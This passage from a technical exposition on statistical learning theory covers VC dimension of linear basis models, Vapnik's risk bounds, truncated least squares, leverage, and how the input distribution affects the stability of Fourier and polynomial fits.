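| where a sum of any 50 out of 100 separate inputs is positive | 50 weights | 100 |

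In the fourth row, cos²x and sin²x add up to 1, so the three functions span only two dimensions. Johnson takes the disc example in the second row from Dudley. A disc is the region where −x² − y² + w₁ + w₂x + w₃y is positive. The first two terms have no adjustable weights, so they act as a fixed threshold curve and do not count.

**Polynomials in several inputs.** The VC dimension of polynomials of degree q in d inputs is C(d + q, q), the number of distinct products of powers up to that degree. A cubic has 4 basis functions with one input, 56 with five and 286 with ten, so with 40 data points, a full cubic in five inputs has more functions than data. With one input, polynomials with m basis functions can produce every labelling of any m distinct points, but with several inputs this also depends on how the points are arranged. For example, quadratics in two inputs have VC dimension 6, but they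 cannot produce every labelling of six points on a circle. The quadratic that defines the circle is zero at all six points, so the matrix of basis function values at those points is not invertible.

The class sin(ax), a sine wave with adjustable frequency, has only one parameter, but the digits of that parameter can encode any number of labels. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) gives an explicit construction as part of a result on neural networks for graphs. The inputs are 4, 16, 64 and so on, and their labels, 1 for yes and 0 for no, form the base-4 digits of a number γ after the point. For example, yes, no, yes gives γ = 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64. The frequency is a = πγ/2. Multiplying a by 4^j moves the jth digit of γ into the units place. The earlier digits then add only whole turns of the wave, which don't change the sine, and the later ones shift the angle by less than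 30 degrees. The sine is therefore at least 0.866 if the label is yes and at most 0.5 if it is no. In the example, the three values are 0.995, 0.383 and 1, so a threshold of 0.7 recovers the labels. A similar construction works with a threshold of zero.

The number of labels grows only because γ has more digits. If γ is stored in 64 bits, it can take at most 2^64 values. A class of N functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂N, so the VC dimension here would be at most 64.

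The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) go further and wrongly assert that sine waves with adjustable frequency and phase can produce every labelling of every set of points. No sine wave is positive at the first, second, third and fifth of five evenly spaced points and negative at the fourth. At evenly spaced points, the sum of a sine wave's values at the two neighbours of a point is a fixed multiple of its value at that point. The multiple would have to be positive because the first three values are positive, and negative because the fourth value is negative and lies between two positive ones. The VC dimension is still infinite, because sine waves can produce every labelling of other sets of points, such as the powers of 4.

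The theorem still holds for a fixed basis. Changing the parameter *a* changes the function itself, whereas a Fourier series fixes its frequencies in advance and adjusts only the weights. A series with a constant, two sines and two cosines has five basis functions, so its VC dimension is 5.

A model that uses 14 functions chosen in advance has VC dimension 14. If the analyst instead searches a list of 100 functions for the 14 that fit best, the VC dimension is higher, because the class contains the weighted sums of every possible selection of 14. In *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017) show that the VC dimension for choosing the best k of D inputs is between about k log₂(2D/k) and 2k log₂(eD/k).

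Pairing the functions shows where the extra capacity comes from. Suppose the 100 functions are separately measured inputs, as in the running example, and are split into 50 pairs. Each pair has two points of its own, where all the other functions are zero. The first function in the pair is 1 at both points, and the second is 1 at one point and −1 at the other. With a positive or negative weight, the first function can give both points either label, and the second can give them opposite labels in either order, so each of the four labellings needs only one function. By choosing one function from each pair to match the labels, a model with only 50 functions can shatter 100 points, as many as a model that uses all 100 functions.

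Larger groups shatter more points per chosen function. Choosing one function from a group of eight can label four points in every way. Dividing the 100 functions into twelve groups of eight and two pairs, then choosing one function from each, shatters 52 points with 14 functions. An analyst who uses the responses to select 14 functions and reports a VC dimension of 14 therefore understates it by a factor of almost four.

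The upper limit comes from counting labellings. Sauer's lemma limits how many each selection of k functions can produce, and multiplying by the number of selections limits the total. *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) obtains a looser upper limit of 6k ln(eD/k) for similar classes. With k = 14 and D = 100, this gives 249, which is too loose to be useful because the full list of 100 functions plus a constant has VC dimension 101.

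How much a search adds to the VC dimension also depends on the functions in the list. If they are powers of a single positive input x, the search adds nothing. By Descartes' rule of signs, a weighted sum of k powers of x has at most k − 1 positive roots, whichever powers it contains. Its sign cannot alternate across k + 1 positive points, which would take k roots, so the VC dimension is still k when a search picks the best k powers.

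### What VC dimension leaves out

The proof for a fixed basis uses nothing except linear independence, so VC dimension is unaffected by most of the things that determined risk in the earlier examples:

- **The target.** Fourteen functions have VC dimension 14 whether they capture nearly all of the target or none of it.
- **The noise.** More noise lowers the best basis size but leaves the VC dimension of every model unchanged.
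- **The distribution of inputs.** The definition looks for the points that are easiest to shatter, even if such inputs almost never occur together. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, contrast this with VC entropy, a related measure that depends on the unknown input distribution.
- **The order of the functions.** Reversing the order changed the risk of the 14-function model more than tenfold, but its VC dimension is 14 either way.
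- **The fitting method.** VC dimension depends on what the weights could produce, not on which weights the method selects. A penalty that discourages large weights without forbidding them leaves it at m. Other versions, which limit the size of the weights, behave differently.

These omissions also make VC dimension very general. It does not depend on the target or the input distribution, so a guarantee based on it can hold for all of them, and the analyst does not have to know or assume which case applies. In classification, finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for such guarantees. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, explains that they cover the worst combination of target and distribution, and that a method's preferences among functions make no difference to them because the worst case can always be one that those preferences do not suit. A worst-case guarantee can therefore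 be far too pessimistic about an ordinary problem.

### Estimating VC dimension by experiment

For many models, such as random forests, nobody has a formula for VC dimension. Vapnik, Esther Levin and Yann LeCun proposed estimating it by simulation in 1994, and McDonald and colleagues describe the procedure. The first step is to generate 2n labelled examples, split them into two halves and reverse the labels in the second half. The next is to train the classifier on all 2n examples and measure its error on each half against the original labels. If the class can shatter all 2n points, the classifier fits the reversed labels perfectly, so its error is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. As n grows past the VC dimension, the classifier can no longer fit both halves, and the gap between the two errors shrinks. Repeating this for several values of n gives a curve, and the estimate is the VC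 dimension whose theoretical curve fits it best.

The procedure recovers the known VC dimension, p + 1, for linear classifiers with p inputs and a constant. McDonald and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true value with high probability if there are enough simulations. Their theorem covers errors as small as one only with more than 6,700 simulated data sets. The procedure also assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest error. If it doesn't, the gap and the estimate both tend to be too small.

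In *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018) adapt the idea to regression. They repeatedly resample the data, fit one model to each half, test each model on the other half and compare the distributions of squared errors. They tried this on linear models, whose VC dimension equals the number of parameters. When the fitted model had the same variables as the model that generated the data, the estimated VC dimension was usually within one or two of the correct number. But with 60 variables and 600 data points, the estimate was about 50. With 2,000 data points, it was 59, 50 or 56, depending on the sample sizes at which they evaluated the curve.

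The results for other fitted models show that the estimate depends on more than VC dimension. When the fitted model left out some of the variables that generated the data, the estimate equalled the smallest sample size on the curve, which was 50 in a case where the full model had only 15 variables. On the winning speeds of 103 Tours de France, the estimate was 4 for models with one, three, four and five variables, although their VC dimensions differ. Mpoudeu and Clarke treat the estimate as the size of the true model and select the fitted model whose size is closest to it. For a fixed basis, the proof already gives h = m, so the experiment adds no information about VC dimension, but it can provide evidence about how many of the basis functions are needed to represent the target.

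## From VC dimension to a limit on risk

For a fixed basis, the VC dimension gives no more information about prediction error than the number of basis functions, m. A VC bound combines the VC dimension with the training error and the sample size to give an upper limit on risk. This limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for a very wide range of targets and input distributions. The proof starts with a single function and then extends the result to a whole class of functions.

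### From one function to a whole class

Take one function f, chosen before seeing the data. Its squared errors on the n training examples are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is the risk of f. The training error is the average of these draws, so it approaches the risk as n grows. If every squared error lies between 0 and some number B, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference:

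P(|training error − risk| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²/B²)

With n = 40, the difference is at most 0.215B with probability at least 95%. The University of Massachusetts lecture notes *Learning Theory* stress that improving accuracy takes far more data than raising confidence. Limiting the difference to 0.1B at 95% confidence takes 185 data points. Making the failure probability 100 times smaller raises this to 415, whereas limiting the difference to 0.01B at 95% confidence raises it to about 18,500.

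The inequality does not apply to the fitted function, because least squares chooses that function to minimize training error. When m = n, the training error is zero, however large the risk.

Cheap confidence offers a way around this. Given a list of N functions fixed in advance, the probability that at least one of them has a difference above t is at most N times the limit for a single function. So with probability at least 1 − η, every function on the list satisfies

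|training error − risk| ≤ B√((ln N + ln(2/η))/(2n))

Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* gives a regression bound for such finite lists. With n = 40, the limit rises only from 0.215B for one function to 0.364B for 1,000. It holds for every function in the list at once, so it also holds for whichever one we choose using the data.

The weighted sums of m functions form an infinite class, so ln N is infinite and gives no useful limit. We can instead imagine a second sample of n fresh examples. If a function's training error is far below its risk, its average error on the second sample will probably be well above its training error too. It is therefore enough to compare the function's average errors on the two samples. Together the samples contain 2n points, on which a class of yes/no functions can produce only finitely many labellings. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of the number of labellings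 is at most h(ln(2n/h) + 1), which replaces ln N. For h = 8 and n = 40 this is 26.4, which equals ln N for a list of about 300 billion functions.

Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, turns squared errors into yes/no answers by asking whether the squared error at each point exceeds a threshold β. The fraction of points above β, added up over all values of β, equals the average squared error. If the sample fractions are close to the true probabilities for every function and every β, the average squared error on the sample is also close to its expected value. The h in the bound is the VC dimension of these thresholded squared errors. It can exceed m, because a squared error is large both when the prediction is too high and when it is too low. Vapnik shows it is less than 9.34 times the number of basis functions.

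The result is called uniform convergence: with high probability, the difference between training error and risk is at most some number ω for every function in the class. Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, spell out what follows for the fit f̂ and the best weighted sum f_m:

risk of f̂ ≤ training error of f̂ + ω ≤ training error of f_m + ω ≤ risk of f_m + 2ω

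The middle step holds because no function in the class has a lower training error than f̂. The estimation error is therefore at most 2ω.

Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, uses what he calls the key theorem to justify controlling every function when only one matters. For bounded losses, minimising the training error leads consistently to the lowest risk in the class if and only if, once n is large, the training error does not fall far below the risk for any function. He concludes that any analysis of the method must be a worst-case analysis.

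That theorem covers the worst function under one given distribution. VC dimension also covers the worst distribution, because it replaces the typical number of labellings on the actual inputs with the largest number on any inputs. Vapnik also gives bounds that use information about the distribution, but he calls them nonconstructive because there is no general way to calculate the quantity they need. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* attributes the idea of data-dependent complexity penalties to the conservatism of distribution-free limits.

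### Why squared error needs a limit on large errors

In classification, the loss on each example is 0 or 1, so B = 1. Squared error has no upper bound, and without one a low training error does not limit the risk. Suppose the response is almost always 0 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 1,000. The function that always predicts zero has a risk of 1,000, but its training error is zero whenever the sample misses the rare value, which happens 96% of the time with 40 points. Increasing the rare value increases the risk without limit and leaves that 96% unchanged.

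A bound B on the squared error requires limits on both the responses and the predictions, because the weights can make the predictions enormous even when the responses are bounded. The degree-9 polynomial with a root-mean-square error of about 1,351 had target values between −1 and 1. The predictions can be limited by restricting the weights or by cutting off extreme values.

Vapnik's alternative is a condition on the tails of the error distribution. Write Q for a function's squared error on a new example. For some power p above 2 and some number τ, every function in the class must satisfy

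(E[Q^p])^(1/p) ≤ τE[Q]

The left side gives large errors more weight than a plain average does, so the condition limits how much of the risk can come from rare, very large errors. With p = 3, normally distributed prediction errors have a ratio of 2.47, while the rare-value example has a ratio of 100. In the example with 100 functions, if the noise is normal, every weighted sum has normal prediction errors, so τ = 2.47 holds for the whole class. Vapnik also treats powers between 1 and 2, which allow heavier tails, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow as p approaches 1.

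### Gaps of order √(h/n) and h/n

Vapnik's bounds all use the same combination of VC dimension, sample size and failure probability η. He calls it ε, but since that letter already stands for noise, it is κ here:

κ = 4[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)]/n

Apart from the logarithm, κ is proportional to h/n. If squared errors lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − η every function in the class satisfies

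risk ≤ training error + (B/2)√κ

The gap is of order √(h/n), so halving it takes roughly four times as much data.

This gap is the same for good and bad functions, which wastes information. A squared error between 0 and B with mean R has a variance of at most BR, so the training error of a low-risk function fluctuates less. Dividing each function's gap by the square root of its risk takes this into account, and gives

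risk − training error ≤ √(Bκ × risk)

Solving for the risk produces what Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, call a uniform relative convergence bound:

risk ≤ training error + (Bκ/2)(1 + √(1 + 4 × training error/(Bκ)))

When the training error is zero, the gap in the relative bound is Bκ, which is of order h/n. When the training error is much larger than Bκ, the gap is close to √(Bκ × training error), which is again of order √(h/n). For example, with B = 1 and κ = 0.01, the earlier bound has a gap of 0.05 whatever the training error. The relative bound has a gap of 0.010 at a training error of 0, 0.028 at 0.05 and 0.055 at 0.25. With these values of B and κ, the relative bound is tighter only when the training error is below 0.2.

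Lee and Cherkassky illustrate the difference with h/n = 0.1, where a gap of order h/n is about 10% and one of order √(h/n) is about 32%. They argue that critics of VC theory have mostly looked at the weaker kind of bound. Their comparison leaves out the constants and the logarithm. With the proved constants, κ is at least about 1.6 at h/n = 0.1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the earlier bound has a gap of at least 0.63, which still limits the risk if the training error is low. The relative bound has a gap of at least κ, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The distinction also helps regression less than classification, because noisy responses keep the training error well above zero unless the model is large enough to fit the noise. In a well-chosen regression model, the relative gap therefore usually shrinks like √(h/n).

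### Vapnik's bound for regression

For squared errors that satisfy the tail condition, Vapnik compares the gap with the risk itself. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the class satisfies

risk − training error ≤ aτ√κ × risk

Here a depends only on p and equals 1.26 when p = 3. Collecting the risk on one side turns this into a multiplicative bound:

risk ≤ training error/(1 − aτ√κ)

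If aτ√κ is 1 or more, the first inequality holds for any function, because training error cannot be negative. The bound is then infinite.

At n = 40 the proved bound is infinite for every basis. For normal errors, the best choice of p makes aτ about 3, so the bound is finite only if κ is below 0.11. At 95% confidence, the confidence part of κ is already 0.44 before adding anything for the basis functions. With eight functions, the bound becomes finite at about 2,300 data points if h is 8, and at about 20,000 if h is 75, Vapnik's upper limit.

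For choosing the degree of a polynomial, Vapnik therefore uses a milder formula. With r = h/n, and h set to the number of basis functions, it is

risk ≤ training error/(1 − √(r − r ln r + (ln n)/(2n)))

and again infinite when the denominator is not positive. The formula keeps the shape of the theorem but changes nearly every constant:

| Quantity | In the theorem | In the practical form |
|---|---|---|
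| Factor in front of κ | 4 | 1 |
| Ratio inside the logarithm | 2n/h | n/h |
| Confidence term | −ln(η/4) | −ln η |
| Failure probability η | chosen by the analyst | 1/√n |
| Tail factor aτ | about 3 for normal errors | 1 |
| VC dimension h | up to 9.34m | m |

The theorem covers only the constants in the middle column. Vapnik justifies the practical constants by their performance in several benchmark studies with small samples, where they often led to better choices of degree than classical criteria did. The practical form is thus an estimate modelled on a bound. Its nominal confidence at n = 40 is 1 − 1/√40, or about 84%, but no theorem supports that figure.

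Lee and Cherkassky make a similar adjustment for classification, and also apply VC bounds there to models with more functions than data points. They say the proved constants, 4 in front and 2 inside the logarithm, make the bound too loose for real data. After comparing the formula with error rates on several data sets, they recommend 3 and 1, or 1 and 1 for clean data. When they mislabel 5% of the examples, the formula with 1 and 1 falls below the test error, so a bound with tuned constants can fail as an upper limit.

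### The practical bound in the example with 40 data points

With the 100 functions in order of decreasing weight, putting the expected training errors from the earlier example into the practical form gives these values:

| Basis size m | Expected training error | Multiplier | Practical bound | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.262 | 1.98 | 0.519 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.127 | 2.91 | 0.369 | 0.166 |
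| 8 | 0.085 | 4.06 | 0.344 | 0.133 |
| 14 | 0.049 | 7.92 | 0.392 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 18.1 | 0.578 | 0.131 |
| 28 | 0.017 | 474 | 7.87 | 0.196 |
| 29 | 0.015 | infinite | infinite | 0.213 |

The bound is lowest at m = 8, where it is 0.344 and the true risk is 0.133. The true risk is lowest at m = 14. The bound is infinite from m = 29 onward, although the expected risk stays finite up to m = 38. The term (ln n)/(2n) makes the bound diverge early. As n grows, this term approaches zero, and the multiplier then becomes infinite only as m approaches n, where the exact risk also diverges.

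The bound is much better for choosing the number of basis functions than for estimating the risk. At m = 8 it overstates the risk by a factor of 2.6, but it is also smallest there, and using eight functions gives a risk only 12% above the minimum. Multiplying the bound by a positive constant would change its values but not the location of its minimum.

A criterion can also be closer to the true risk than another and still lead to a worse choice of the number of functions. With 14 functions, the expected error on fresh responses at the training inputs is about two thirds of the true risk at new inputs, whereas the VC bound is more than three times the true risk. But minimising the expected error at the training inputs selects 23 functions, which, as calculated earlier, gives a risk 23% above the minimum.

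The VC bound favours small models at other noise levels too:

| Noise variance | Best basis size | Basis size with the lowest bound | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.04 | 14 | 8 | 12% |
| 0.16 | 9 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 13% |

When m is small, the multiplier grows faster than the true ratio of expected risk to expected training error. Between m = 2 and m = 5, the multiplier grows by 47%, while the true ratio grows by only 18%.

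VC dimension does not depend on the target or the order of the functions, but the bound depends on both because it includes the training error. When the 100 functions are added in random order, the average training error with 14 of them is 0.585 instead of 0.049, which raises the bound from 0.39 to 4.6. Both the bound and the true average risk then increase from the first function onward, so minimizing the bound correctly selects the empty model. These calculations use average training errors. With a single data set, the training error fluctuates, which shifts the minimum of the bound.

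### An average and a guarantee

In the same setting, the VC bound leads to a much larger sample size than exact theory does. In exact theory with m = 8, the expected risk exceeds that of the best weighted sum by a fraction m/(n − m − 1), which falls to 10% at n = 89. In the VC bound with 95% confidence, κ falls to 0.1 only when n is about 2,560 for h = 8, or about 22,000 for h = 75.

The figures 89 and 2,560 answer different questions. The exact formula gives an average over training sets for independent normal inputs, and compares the fit with the best weighted sum. The bound compares risk with training error, for every function in the class, in at least 95% of training sets and under any distribution that satisfies its conditions. To separate these differences, one can ask how many data points are needed before the risk of an eight-function fit is at most 10% above its training error:

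| Requirement | Data points |
|---|---|
| Expected risk against expected training error, normal inputs and noise | 173 |
| In 95% of training sets, normal inputs and noise | about 940 |
| Practical form of the bound | about 8,200 |
| Proved constants in κ, but h = 8 and a tail factor of 1 | about 42,000 |
| Proved constants, h = 75 and the tail factor for normal errors | about 4.2 million |

Going from an average to a 95% guarantee multiplies the required sample size by more than five, even when the analyst knows the distribution. Most of this increase comes from the randomness of the training error, since a single function fixed in advance, with nothing to estimate, needs about 630 points. The remaining increase, from 940 to 4.2 million, comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for all functions and distributions at once, and from slack in the proof.

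Later proofs have removed part of that slack. The bounds for yes/no functions rest on an inequality with a constant in its exponent, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy is roughly inversely proportional to that constant. Vapnik recounts that the constant was 1/8 in the first proof, in 1968, 1/4 in 1979, and 1 in a proof that Léon Bottou showed him in 1991. In the special case of thresholds on a line, the exact value for large samples is 2.

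The upper limit on the uniform gap is also of nearly the right order for the worst distribution. Vapnik cites lower limits of order √(h/n), which differ from the upper ones only by a logarithmic factor. But these lower limits apply to the function with the largest gap, which least squares may never select. A proof that considers only the fitted function can therefore give a faster rate.

### Network size for radial basis functions

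Niyogi and Girosi use uniform convergence to work out how large a model should be. Their model is a weighted sum of m bell-shaped functions of k inputs, called radial basis functions. Training chooses the centres as well as the weights, so the basis is not fixed and each function adds k + 1 adjustable numbers. They assume bounded responses and limit the sum of the absolute weights, which keeps the squared error bounded. They also assume that the target belongs to a class of smooth functions that such sums approximate well.

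Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most of order

1/m + √((mk ln(mn) + ln(1/δ))/n)

The first term limits the approximation error and the second the estimation error. For the second they count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy, instead of using VC dimension, but the argument again covers the whole class at once. Setting all constants to 1 and minimising the sum gives

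best m ∝ (n/(k ln n))^(1/3)

Ignoring the logarithm, the best number of functions grows tenfold when the amount of data grows a thousandfold. For a fixed basis whose approximation error also falls as 1/m, the earlier calculation gave a best m proportional to √n, which would grow about 32-fold. The results differ because the estimation term is of order √(m/n) here and m/n there. Niyogi and Girosi point out that Andrew Barron had obtained a faster rate for a different kind of network, with an estimation term of order mk(ln n)/n. Minimising Barron's bound again gives a best m proportional to √n, ignoring the logarithm. The exponent 1/3 therefore comes from the method of proof at least as much as from the learning problem.

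Their bound diverges if m grows in proportion to n, but they note that only a matching lower limit could show that the error does too. The sample sizes are also far from practical. Their plot of combinations of m and n with equal guaranteed error covers 1,000 to 2,000 basis functions and 10¹² to 10¹⁶ examples.

The theorem does not transfer directly to fixed bases because its centres are learned. Learning the centres is why the approximation error can fall as 1/m whatever the number of inputs, whereas the rate for the fixed bases discussed earlier worsened with every added input. It also means that the best fit has no exact formula. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest training error, but Niyogi and Girosi acknowledge that in practice training usually finds only a local minimum. The journal version (Niyogi and Girosi, 1996) covers targets from certain Sobolev spaces, which are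 classes of functions defined by their smoothness.

### Truncated least squares

For a fixed basis, fitting the weights by least squares and then clipping every prediction to the range from −M to M allows a bound of order m/n without any assumption about the inputs. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 would have kept the degree-9 polynomial, whose error was about 1,351, within 2 of the target everywhere.

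*Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2010) explains why such a result is needed. Textbooks often stop at the fixed-input error of σ²m/n, which can mislead readers, because it does not imply a similar limit at new inputs. Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk proved a limit for the clipped fit. It requires that the average squared response at any given input be at most M². In the form given by Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, the bound is

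average excess risk ≤ cM²m(ln n + 1)/n + 8 × approximation error

where c is a fixed constant. The factor 8 does little harm if the approximation error is itself of order m/n, as *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* observes. Otherwise the bound does not show that the fit approaches the best weighted sum, even with unlimited data. For the straight line in Bishop's sine example, eight times the approximation error is 1.57, while predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of only 0.5.

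Mourtada and colleagues remove both the factor 8 and the logarithm:

average excess risk ≤ approximation error + 8M²m/n

The rate matches the exact results, but with M² in place of the noise variance σ². In the sine example with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, M² is 1.06 and σ² is 0.0625, so the estimation term is 136 times σ²m/n. For a cubic, the estimation term is 3.4 with ten data points and 0.034 with 1,000. Mourtada and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the dependence on M² is unavoidable in general, even when there is no noise. The theorem does not apply to the example with 100 functions, because the normally distributed inputs in that example allow arbitrarily large target values, so no finite M exists.

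Clipping is essential because, under this assumption alone, any method that returns an ordinary weighted sum can fail, even with one basis function and bounded responses. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) also clips the predictions in its proof about polynomial regression. It shows that clipping at a suitable level does not increase the training error, then applies a uniform bound to the clipped polynomials. The proof requires n to be at least m ln(2en/m) + ln 192. The first term of this requirement is the same count of labellings as in Vapnik's κ.

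The bound for truncated least squares limits the average risk over training sets, and individual fits can be much worse. Mourtada and colleagues construct distributions with bounded responses for which the clipped fit's risk exceeds that of the best weighted sum by a fixed multiple of M², with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The average excess can still be small because a clipped fit is no longer a weighted sum of the basis functions, so fits from other training sets can predict better than the best weighted sum and offset these failures. The same paper gives a more elaborate estimator whose risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, exceeds that of the best weighted sum by at most a constant times M²(m ln(n/m) + ln(1/δ))/n.

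## Why bases of equal size can carry different risk

VC bounds hold for every input distribution, so they do not account for the particular distribution in a problem. But two models with the same number of basis functions can have very different estimation errors, depending on where the inputs fall. If the analyst also penalises large weights, the error depends on the choice of basis, even among bases that produce the same set of curves.

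### Leverage and the minimum cost of a function

The leverage ℓᵢ of a training point is how much the fitted value at xᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by 1 and the other responses stay the same. It is the ith diagonal entry of the matrix H. For least squares, each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the n leverages add up to m. A straight line fitted to ten evenly spaced points has leverage 0.345 at each end and 0.103 at the two middle points. A degree-9 polynomial fitted to the same points has leverage 1 at all of them, because it reproduces every response.

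Leverage also determines the error at a new input x₀. Let ℓ be the leverage that x₀ would have if it joined the n training inputs. When the target lies inside the model, the variance of the least-squares prediction at x₀ is σ²ℓ/(1 − ℓ). Averaging over the inputs gives

excess risk = σ² E[ℓ/(1 − ℓ)]

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* proves that no method has a lower worst-case excess risk than least squares over all targets in the model. This holds for every input distribution and noise variance, even if the method uses knowledge of both.

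Uneven leverage raises the excess risk, because ℓ/(1 − ℓ) grows faster as ℓ approaches 1. If every new point has leverage 0.35, the excess risk is 0.54σ². If half have leverage 0.1 and half 0.6, the average leverage is still 0.35, but the excess risk is 0.81σ². In the uneven case, a few points determine much of the fit, so their noise averages out less.

The same reasoning gives a floor. The leverages of n + 1 points add up to m, and a new point has the same distribution as the others, so its average leverage is m/(n + 1). The excess risk is lowest if the leverage always equals this average, which gives

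excess risk ≥ σ²m/(n − m + 1)

With n = 40 and m = 14, the floor is 0.52σ². The formula for independent normal functions, σ²m/(n − m − 1), gives 0.56σ², which is 8% more. Normal inputs therefore have close to the lowest possible excess risk when m is well below n, but at m = 38 their excess risk is three times the floor.

This result supports using the number of functions to judge risk, because the floor depends only on m, n and σ². Every added function raises the lowest worst-case error that any method could achieve with any distribution of random inputs. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* also gives conditions under which m, n and σ² are nearly enough to determine the excess risk. If no weighted sum of the functions is close to zero too often, and the functions rarely take extreme values, the excess risk approaches σ²m/n as n grows relative to m.

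However, the number of basis functions does not give a matching upper bound on the risk. Suppose we divide an interval into 14 equal pieces and fit a separate constant on each, so that m and the VC dimension are both 14. With 40 uniformly random inputs, each piece has a 5% chance of being empty, and the chance that at least one is empty is about 55%. The data then contain no information about the target's height on the empty piece. Since that height could be anything, the worst-case excess risk is infinite for every method.

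### Fourier functions and polynomials at random points

Fourier functions and polynomials differ in how evenly they spread leverage. To compare them, write each model in terms of orthonormal functions, which have an average square of 1 and average products of zero over the input distribution. Then add up their squares at each input:

k(x) = φ₁(x)² + … + φₘ(x)²

The average of k(x) is always m. If the training inputs represent the distribution well, ΦᵀΦ/n is close to the identity matrix, so the leverage at x is about k(x)/n.

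With uniform inputs, k(x) equals m everywhere for a Fourier series, because sin² and cos² of the same angle add up to 1. For polynomials with uniform inputs on the interval from −1 to 1, the orthonormal functions are rescaled Legendre polynomials, and k(x) rises to m² at the ends. With m = 14, k(x) is 8.6 in the middle and 196 at the ends. For n = 40, k(x)/n would give an end point a leverage of 4.9, which is impossible because leverage cannot exceed 1. So 40 uniform inputs cannot represent the distribution well enough for a polynomial with 14 weights, and it takes at least 196 to bring this value down to 1.

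Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2011), in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations*, turn this into a condition for stability. Let K be the largest value of k(x). They call the fit stable if all eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/n lie between 1/2 and 3/2, and they prove that

P(unstable) ≤ 2m e^(−0.108n/K)

When the fit is stable, noise contributes at most 2σ²m/n to the average squared error at new inputs. For the probability of instability to be at most 2/n, it is enough that K ≤ 0.054n/ln n. At n = 40, no basis satisfies this condition, since K would have to be below 0.59 and is never less than 1. At n = 10,000, the limit on K is 58.7. Cohen and colleagues also give guarantees for inputs that the analyst spaces deliberately, and these allow some functions even with 40 points:

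| Functions and inputs | K | Largest guaranteed m, 10,000 random inputs | Largest guaranteed m, 40 planned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, uniform | m | 57 | 39 |
| Polynomials, Chebyshev | 2m − 1 | 29 | 7 |
| Polynomials, uniform | m² | 7 | 4 |

The Chebyshev distribution in the second row puts more inputs near the ends of the interval. It is the distribution of x = cos t when the angle t is uniform. The orthonormal polynomials in x then become cosines in t, so polynomials with these inputs behave almost like a Fourier series.

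With Fourier functions, equally spaced inputs can bring the estimation error below the floor for random inputs. For 40 equally spaced inputs and 15 functions, ΦᵀΦ/n is the identity, so if the target lies inside the model, the estimation error at new uniform inputs is σ²m/n = 0.375σ². The floor for 40 independent random inputs is 0.58σ².

The guarantees are sufficient conditions, and a fit can be stable even when they are far from met. But the difference between m and m² reflects a real difference in the sample size needed. *Stability of Least Squares Approximation under Random Sampling* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) shows that polynomials with uniformly random inputs need a sample size of order m², up to a logarithmic factor, to be stable.

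The effect appears even without noise. Cohen and colleagues fitted polynomials to exact values of 1/(1 + 25x²) and recorded the degree with the smallest error for each sample size. On average, the best degree grew roughly as √n with uniform inputs and almost in proportion to n with Chebyshev inputs. Their comparison curves, 2.5√n and 0.7n, give degrees of about 35 and 140 at n = 200. Only the distribution of the inputs differed between the two cases.

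Using the input distribution also improves the bound for clipped fits. Without assumptions about the inputs, the estimation term was of order M²m/n, where M² limits the average squared response. If the target lies between −L and L and the stability condition holds, Cohen and colleagues obtain

average excess risk ≤ (1 + 2ε) × approximation error + 8σ²m/n + 8L²/n^r

Here ε shrinks as n grows, and a larger r makes the last term smaller but requires a smaller K. With r = 1 and n = 10,000, the factor in front of the approximation error is 1.05. The main estimation term now contains the noise variance instead of M², so the bound is far tighter when the noise is weak. Clipping is still necessary. The model with a constant on each piece has K = m, so it becomes stable with high probability as n grows, but a piece can always be empty, and without clipping its error is unbounded.

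### The same functions in other coordinates

A Fourier basis and a polynomial basis with equal m can produce different sets of curves, called their spans. One span has many bases. For instance, 1, x and x² have the same span as the first three Legendre polynomials, 1, x and (3x² − 1)/2. Switching between bases with the same span replaces Φ with ΦA for some invertible matrix A and changes the weights from w to A⁻¹w. The model still contains the same curves, so its VC dimension is the same.

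Plain least squares also gives the same predictions, because it finds the closest point in the same subspace. *Fitting very flexible models* (Hogg and Villar, 2021) describes this as a property of the traditional case, in which the model has fewer functions than data points. alexshtf fitted degree-5 polynomials to 50 points, in powers of x and in Legendre form, and the two curves looked identical. The choice of basis can still affect rounding errors, since high powers of x resemble one another and make ΦᵀΦ hard to invert accurately.

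Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, does depend on the basis. It minimises

training error + λ(w₁² + … + wₘ²)

for some positive λ. Multiplying a function by 10 divides the weight it needs by 10, and so divides its penalty by 100. More generally, equal penalties in one basis correspond to unequal penalties in another. Minimum-norm fits have the same dependence, as Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, show for several polynomial bases.

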